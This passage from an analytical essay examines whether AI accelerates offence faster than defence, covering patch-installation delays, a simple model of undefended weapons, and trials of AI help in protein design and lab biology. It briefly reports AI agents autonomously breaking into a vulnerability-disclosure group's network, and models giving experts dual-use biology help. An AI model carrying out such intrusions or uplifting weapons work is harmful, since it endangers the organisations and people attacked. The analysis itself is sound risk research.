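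Epoch AI, an outside research organisation, confirmed part of Anthropic's claim after reviewing the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, so the evidence is strongest for the ability that is more useful to attackers. Defenders can also use exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is serious and shows which repairs are urgent.

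The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated attack against a company network that it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos and GPT-5.5, a later model from OpenAI, have completed tests of this kind without human help. Microsoft describes a similar 32-step test and notes that the simulated network had no defenders. A real security team might have noticed the attack and stopped it.

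Restricted access to models of this class ended on 9 June, about two months after the announcement, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. Its safeguards, which sent some requests to a weaker model, may have preserved much of the head start. The arrival of equally capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, is a more lasting limit. The UK institute estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months.

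A simple calculation shows how much repair such a delay allows. If organisations repair flaws at a constant rate with a median of 87 days, the share still open after t days is

(1/2)^(t/87)

That leaves 62% of flaws open after two months, 38% after four and 19% after seven. The calculation starts when a flaw becomes public, so defenders would also have to find the flaw and write the patch in the same period. It probably also underestimates how long the last flaws stay open, because the slowest organisations may never install the patches.

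Access to the leading models was also uneven. A reader's comment under Schneier's article quotes Madhavapeddy's complaint that small open-source teams did not have them, with an appeal for anyone at Project Glasswing to help. Large companies depend on many programs that such teams maintain, so giving only the companies a head start leaves some of the software they rely on unchecked.

### Writing a patch and installing it

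Installation now takes much longer than writing the patch. Measured from the patch's release, the time that a typical organisation is exposed to attack is

exposed time = repair time − time to exploit

With a repair time of 87 days and a time to exploit of −7, the exposed time is 94 days, only seven of which come before the patch exists. If attackers still took 63 days, as they did in 2018, the exposed time would be 24 days. These totals are rough, because they combine a median with an average from a different set of flaws, and Moody's counts from disclosure rather than from the patch. But the gap between 7 and 87 is large enough that better data would probably not reverse the conclusion.

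Even an AI system that wrote a perfect patch the moment an attack began would therefore shorten the typical exposure by only about a week. It would help more against the most secretive attackers, who may use a flaw for months before anyone notices. In those cases, discovering the attack takes the most time, and no one can write or install a patch until then.

Users can take years to install patches. Of Microsoft's detections involving the five flaws that appeared most often, 58% involved a single flaw first disclosed in 2020. Attackers do not need AI or a new discovery when so many computers still lack a six-year-old patch. Microsoft also found that a newly started cloud program typically faced its first attempted attack after 5.3 hours.

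Organisations have good reasons to be careful about installing patches. A patch can break other software, so they test it first, and they may have to shut down a service to install it. A large organisation may not know every place where it uses the faulty program. Hiring more programmers to write patches would not solve any of these problems.

Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, argues that organisations "can't patch their way out of AI" and should instead measure how quickly they can limit an attack. They can, for instance, restrict what each program and user may do, so that one break-in does less damage. Microsoft (2026) similarly recommends that security teams report how much exposure they have removed rather than how many patches they have installed.

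Containing an attack can also be slow. In September 2026 AI agents broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group that warns organisations about flaws, and worked inside its network without human direction. According to Symantec's analysis, detection took 19 minutes, the response began 19 hours later, and containment took another nine hours. Detection made up about 1% of the total, so speeding it up alone would have saved little time.

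Automatic updates remove most of the installation delay for many phones and web browsers, because the maker can install a patch without waiting for each owner to act. Hospitals, factories and power companies have more reason to wait, since a faulty update could stop equipment that people depend on.

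## What the record implies if AI speeds up research

Attackers now exploit software flaws much sooner than they used to, but organisations still take months to install patches. If AI speeds up physics, chemistry and biology in the same uneven way, new weapons could arrive faster than the defences and treaties meant to deal with them.

The danger depends on which steps speed up. If every step became ten times faster, the world would have as many weapons with no defense against them at any one time as before, but each would stay that way for a tenth as long. If only discovery and weapon-making sped up that much, a simple model gives almost 14 times as many such weapons. So far AI has helped more with design than with laboratory work.

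### The last century at ten times the speed

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technical progress in less than a decade. It illustrates this by replaying the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. In this version, the United States starts the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, wrote that the government would probably have taken a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

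In the replay, about 200 days pass between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test. The real interval was about 2,400 days, so at ten times the speed the figure should be 240, though the error does not affect the argument.

The replay speeds up politics as well as science, so the first international control on nuclear energy takes effect less than two years after the discovery of fission, instead of 18.6 years. If science had run ten times faster while diplomats kept their real pace, the control would have come about 18 years after the first nuclear test instead of 12, and scientists would have made 186 years' worth of progress by then. This estimate probably exaggerates the gap, because a faster arms race would have given governments a stronger reason to negotiate.

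The argument for expecting AI to speed up research is that once AI systems do as much research as people, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that running an AI model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year, and that the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers by about 25 every year.

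Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that, given both effects, a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. In their conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold each year, or about 10 million times in ten years. They raise the requirement to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the growth in AI effort still exceeds it by a factor of about a thousand.

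That allowance for physical limits is a guess, and it assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for missing equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could reuse old data, simulate some experiments, design better ones and eventually build robots to run them. They add that mathematics and computer science could advance enough to make up for slower fields. This is a good reply about average progress, but it does not apply to a particular weapon, because a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium however much mathematics has advanced.

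The speed-up could also be smaller in AI research itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could slow it, but considers at least some acceleration plausible.

### Two clocks

People and institutions would not speed up as much as research. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to living through the last century while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, which would leave people a tenth of the time to understand the same inventions. AI advisers might help, but leaders would still have to absorb the advice, and many institutions work to fixed schedules.

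Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, apply the idea to defence planning. They work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs. They describe two clocks, one for how fast a country develops its defences and another for how fast its enemies gain new options from science. Planners have relied on the clocks staying roughly in step, and they expect AI to change that.

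Defence programmes move very slowly. The United States formally began building the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles, in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. It plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

To show that the science clock has sped up, Generous and colleagues compare AI's results with earlier trends:

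| Problem | What AI achieved | When the old trend would have got there |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein shapes | AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, came close to laboratory measurements | The 2070s |
| Weather simulation | One AI model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional methods | 2045, from faster computers alone |
| Finding stable materials | Nearly 400,000 new compounds | After about 160 years, at 2,500 a year |

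These three examples are good evidence of faster discovery but weak evidence of faster weapon-making. The authors chose them as successes, and all three are mainly calculations. Someone still has to make a predicted material and find a use for it. The authors also wrote in November 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

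Controls on AI may take longer to establish than controls on missiles did. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit missile launchers in 1972 because they could count each other's launchers by satellite. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI is much harder to count, so rival governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. It also warns that an AI race would leave leaders less time to act in a crisis, so some might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

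Governments could also react too quickly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that rapid progress might push them into restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. A short control lag is therefore not always a sign of success.

### A model of undefended weapons

A simple model shows how uneven acceleration could affect defence. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose scientists make r dangerous discoveries a year. Each one becomes a weapon after W years and has a countermeasure after D years. (W and D are lengths of time here, not dates.) Each weapon is then undefended for D − W years, and the average number of undefended weapons at any time is

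r(D − W)

The same rule applies to hospital beds. If ten patients arrive each day and stay for five days, they fill 50 beds on average.

The nerve agent tabun roughly fits W = 5.5 and D = 19, counting from Schrader's discovery in 1936 and treating pralidoxime as the countermeasure. With these values, the average number of undefended weapons is 13.5r. If there is one dangerous discovery every ten years, r is 0.1 and the world has 1.35 undefended weapons on average.

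Now suppose that everything speeds up by a factor of s. Discoveries arrive s times as often, but both lags are s times shorter:

sr(D/s − W/s) = r(D − W)

The number of undefended weapons stays the same. If s is 10, each one is undefended for 1.35 years instead of 13.5.

If only discovery and weapon-making speed up, the countermeasure still takes 19 years:

sr(D − W/s) = r(sD − W)

With s = 10, the number of undefended weapons rises from 13.5r to 184.5r. In the example of one discovery a decade, it would rise from 1.35 to more than 18.

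The table compares several cases. In the last row, half of each lag is construction or manufacturing, which keeps its old pace.

| What becomes ten times faster | Years to a weapon | Years to a countermeasure | Undefended years per weapon | Undefended weapons at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 19 | 13.5 | 13.5r |
| Everything | 0.55 | 1.9 | 1.35 | 13.5r |
| Discovery only | 5.5 | 19 | 13.5 | 135r |
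| Discovery and weapon-making | 0.55 | 19 | 18.45 | 184.5r |
| Everything except construction | 3.0 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 74r |

Most of the increase comes from more discoveries, and the rest from building each weapon faster. Defenders would therefore have to speed up as much as discovery does just to keep the number of undefended weapons from rising. If defenders became only five times faster while discovery and weapon-making became ten times faster, there would be 32.5r undefended weapons, more than twice as many as before.

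The size of the effect depends on the dates chosen. If we count from the 1932 findings and treat atropine as the countermeasure, the weapon lag is about 10 years and the countermeasure lag is about 16. When only discovery and weapon-making speed up, the number of undefended weapons then rises from 6r to 150r. This is a 25-fold increase, compared with about 14-fold in the main example.

In the model, every dangerous discovery becomes a weapon and every weapon eventually has a countermeasure. In reality, most discoveries probably do not become weapons, and there is still no adequate defence against intercontinental nuclear missiles. The model also counts all weapons equally, though a new germ could do far more harm than a new kind of shell.

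A countermeasure might also make war more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country with a truly effective missile defence could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) as a way to "fast-track all future military innovation". They argue that if a country were about to gain such an advantage, its rivals might attack while they still could.

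Some defences can be prepared before a discovery is made. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest installing ultraviolet lights that kill germs indoors, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems to detect new diseases. These could work against germs that nobody has made yet, so their countermeasure lag could be zero or negative. They would be most valuable if discoveries came too fast for defenders to respond to each one.

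### When construction keeps its old pace

Weapons need materials and buildings as well as research. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) imagines a machine that becomes superintelligent within minutes and plans an attack. If the plan needs billions of doses of a virus, for example, those doses "simply cannot come into being for some time". People could use the delay to stop the attack.

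Let c be the share of the weapon lag that keeps its old pace. When the rest speeds up by a factor of s, the new lag is

W(c + (1 − c)/s)

If c is one half and s is 10, a lag of 5.5 years falls to about 3 years. Even with instant research, it could not fall below 2.75 years.

The atomic bomb shows how much difference this makes. Construction accounted for about two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's spending, but the time it took matters more here. If everything before September 1942, when the major commitment began, had taken a tenth as long and everything afterwards had kept its real pace, the first test would have come about 3.2 years after the discovery of fission. It actually came after 6.6 years, and in the replay it came after 240 days.

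Better research could also have reduced the amount of construction. If AI had identified the best method in advance, the Americans might have needed only one or two kinds of plant instead of several. The 3.2 years also include research at Los Alamos, which AI could have shortened.

Construction limits both how fast a country can build each weapon and how many it can build at once. In the table's first row, about 5.5r weapons are in development at any time. In the last row, 30r are, because ten times as many discoveries arrive and each takes about three years to develop. Without many more factories, governments would have to delay or abandon most of those projects. The model therefore probably overstates the number of new weapons that need large plants.

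Software has no such protection, because an attacker can copy a program at almost no cost. Biological weapons are in between. An army needs a factory and a way to deliver the germs, but a small group might need much less if the disease spread from person to person.

Construction may not stay slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that robots will eventually build factories and more robots, which could double industrial output every few years or even months. They think this would start gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

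Slow construction also delays defenders, who must make masks, vaccines and interceptors. If half of each lag stays the same and the other half shrinks tenfold, the average undefended period falls from 13.5 to 7.4 years. But the number of undefended weapons rises from 13.5r to 74r, because discoveries come ten times as often while the lags shrink by less than half.

### Large defenders and small attackers

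*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes one way faster science could make people safer. New technology is usually expensive at first, so large organisations get it before small groups do. Most people do not want to cause mass deaths, so groups that want to are likely to be small and to have only older technology.

Suppose the number of technical capabilities grows by a rate g each year. A share p of them helps defenders and a share q helps attackers. Large organisations can use each new capability at once, while small groups have to wait T years. If all the attackers are small groups, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is

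p(1 + g)^T / q

Faster growth increases this ratio because a small group T years behind then lacks more of the latest technology. If T is 20 years, the ratio is 1.8 times p/q when growth, g, is 3%, and 3.2 times p/q when g is 6%. The ratio rises even if most discoveries favour attackers, though it may still be low.

The history of weapons partly supports Clancy. Germany was making sarin by 1945, but about half a century passed before a Japanese cult used it. Only states have built nuclear weapons. Defenders can also recruit openly and attract enormous effort in an emergency. Clancy notes that about one in 20 to 25 scientific papers published in 2020 concerned Covid-19.

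The benefit depends on the time small groups take to catch up, T, staying as long as before. If science becomes ten times faster and T falls from 20 years to two, the ratio stays the same. AI could shorten T by giving small groups some of the expertise that only large organisations used to have.

Clancy considers this possibility too. If AI immediately gives small groups a share x of the capabilities that they would otherwise have to wait for, the ratio becomes

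p / (q((1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x))

The published formula ends with 1 instead of x, which appears to be a misprint because the 1 does not follow from the previous step. In the corrected version, faster science still favours defenders, but the ratio cannot exceed p/(qx), however fast science becomes. If AI gives small groups half of the restricted capabilities, that limit is twice p/q.

The assumption that only small groups attack is a bigger limitation. Governments made nearly all the physical weapons in this history, and they often had technology as good as their enemies'. In a conflict between two equally advanced countries, T is zero and the ratio is p/q. Clancy's model is therefore useful for thinking about terrorism but of little use for thinking about an arms race.

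Counting capabilities also leaves out how many people can use them. Sotos supposes that N people are each able to cause the collapse of civilisation, and that each has a chance P of doing so in any year. The number of years until the chance of collapse reaches 50% is

ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − P))

Suppose, hypothetically, that 3,000 people have access to a very dangerous capability, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it in an attack. It would take 231 years for the chance of at least one attack to reach 50%. With 30,000 people, it would take 23 years. Wider access to one such capability can therefore increase the risk even while defenders gain many others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

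Clancy moved the argument about large and small groups to an appendix after finding that it barely changed the overall results. In a rough estimate, an extra year's worth of better science reduces the annual risk from engineered germs by only about 0.26%.

Clancy also discusses the argument that science should speed up because, if new dangers and their remedies both arrive sooner, the world spends less time exposed to the dangers. Forecasts from one tournament fit this argument. Clancy calculates from them that experts put the annual risk of an engineered germ killing more than 1% of humanity at 0.41% from 2030 to 2050, falling to 0.13% by 2100. But these figures exclude worlds transformed by AI. The argument also requires remedies to speed up about as much as dangers, so uneven acceleration would undermine it.

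### Whether the balance between attack and defence changes

A different objection is that the offence-defence balance has rarely changed for long, even during technological revolutions. War deaths per head show almost no long-term trend between 1400 and 2013, though armies went from swords to missiles. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but attackers have not taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

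One proposed explanation is that attackers also have to defend themselves. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacks easier might therefore give neither side a lasting advantage.

War deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defense. They depend partly on how many losses a country will accept before it stops fighting. Trenches gave defenders a strong advantage for much of the First World War, but millions of soldiers still died. Losses from computer crime are also hard to interpret, because people and companies avoid putting valuable things online if they cannot protect them.

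The balance between attack and defense has sometimes changed a great deal. Polish and British codebreakers read Enigma messages for years, but free software now offers encryption that is far harder to break. Long-range missiles, by contrast, shifted the balance toward attackers after 1957, and defenders have not recovered the advantage.

Even a temporary change could do enormous harm. War deaths per person have varied roughly a hundredfold between peaceful and violent periods, although the long-term average is stable. One violent period with nuclear or biological weapons could be too destructive for the balance to recover. The historical record also cannot include a disaster that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to record it.

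The past may also be a poor guide because faster research does not shorten every delay. In 1915 British troops had hoods against chlorine within 45 days, months before the Germans used phosgene against them. If the Germans had introduced a new gas every month and each had required a new defense that took 45 days, the troops would always have been unprotected against at least one.

Faster work on both sides can also favour attackers at first. Suppose an attacker and a defender each search a random part of a program and find every flaw in the part they search. If each covers a share f, the share of flaws that only the attacker finds is

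f(1 − f)

When the attacker and the defender each search 1% of the program, the attacker alone finds about 1% of the flaws. When each searches 10%, that share rises to 9%, because they mostly look in different places. The share is 9% again when each searches 90%, and about 1% when each searches 99%, because by then the defender has found nearly everything. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this general pattern in 2019.

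AI helps only defenders who keep investing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who spends something will beat a defender who spends nothing. Some large technology companies pay teams to look for unknown flaws, but many smaller organisations cannot. AI could therefore make the best-defended companies safer while leaving others more exposed.

### What AI has sped up so far

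AI should help most with problems whose answers are easy to check. Generous and colleagues give the example of finding new ways to factor large numbers, which could help break codes. They estimate that half a dozen experts might produce one promising idea a year for about a million dollars. AI could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. It would be worth using even if each idea were far less likely to succeed.

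Biology is harder to check because someone has to make the molecule and test it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had designed small proteins that attach to chosen target proteins, as many medicines must. Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. It also completed complex chemical analysis in minutes, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026).

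Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 proteins that Claude designed, and 354 of them (27%) worked. Claude designed them by choosing and running tools that biologists already use (Vonk 2026, *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*). Claude sped up the work of a specialist who knows how to operate those tools, but not the laboratory tests.

OpenAI's results in November relied less on specialised tools. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, while specialised models supplied the sequences of building blocks and chose which designs to test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) attached to their targets. At least one design attached to each of the five targets.

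The same report compares this with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The tests probably used different targets, so the rates do not show exactly how far behind GPT-6.2 was. GPT-6.2 did better at redesigning parts of small antibodies, where 128 of 182 new versions attached to their targets, but this task was easier because the original antibodies already worked.

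These experiments show that general-purpose AI can now do a useful part of molecular design. But designing a protein that attaches to a target is only an early step towards a medicine or an antidote. Testing would probably take far longer than design, as it did with the Covid-19 vaccines, though AI could help more with diseases for which nobody has found a good design.

Laboratory skill has been harder to speed up, at least for beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

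Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. When growing cells, 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. More AI users than non-users also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

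The models often gave wrong answers when participants asked for specific genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better for learning to use equipment.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could have missed even a large benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less reliable than the main result.

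The models in the trial are also more than a year old. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, assessed a newer OpenAI model in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It found that the model gave experts meaningful help with work that could have both peaceful and harmful uses, but that the experts still had to make up for the model's limited judgement. SecureBio's own specialists made the assessment, and it was not a trial of laboratory work, so it cannot show how a beginner would do with the same model.

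If AI continues to help experts more than beginners, small groups will find it harder to catch up with large organisations, which Clancy's argument depends on. But government weapons laboratories are among the organisations that employ the most experts, and faster work there would not favour defenders in the same way.
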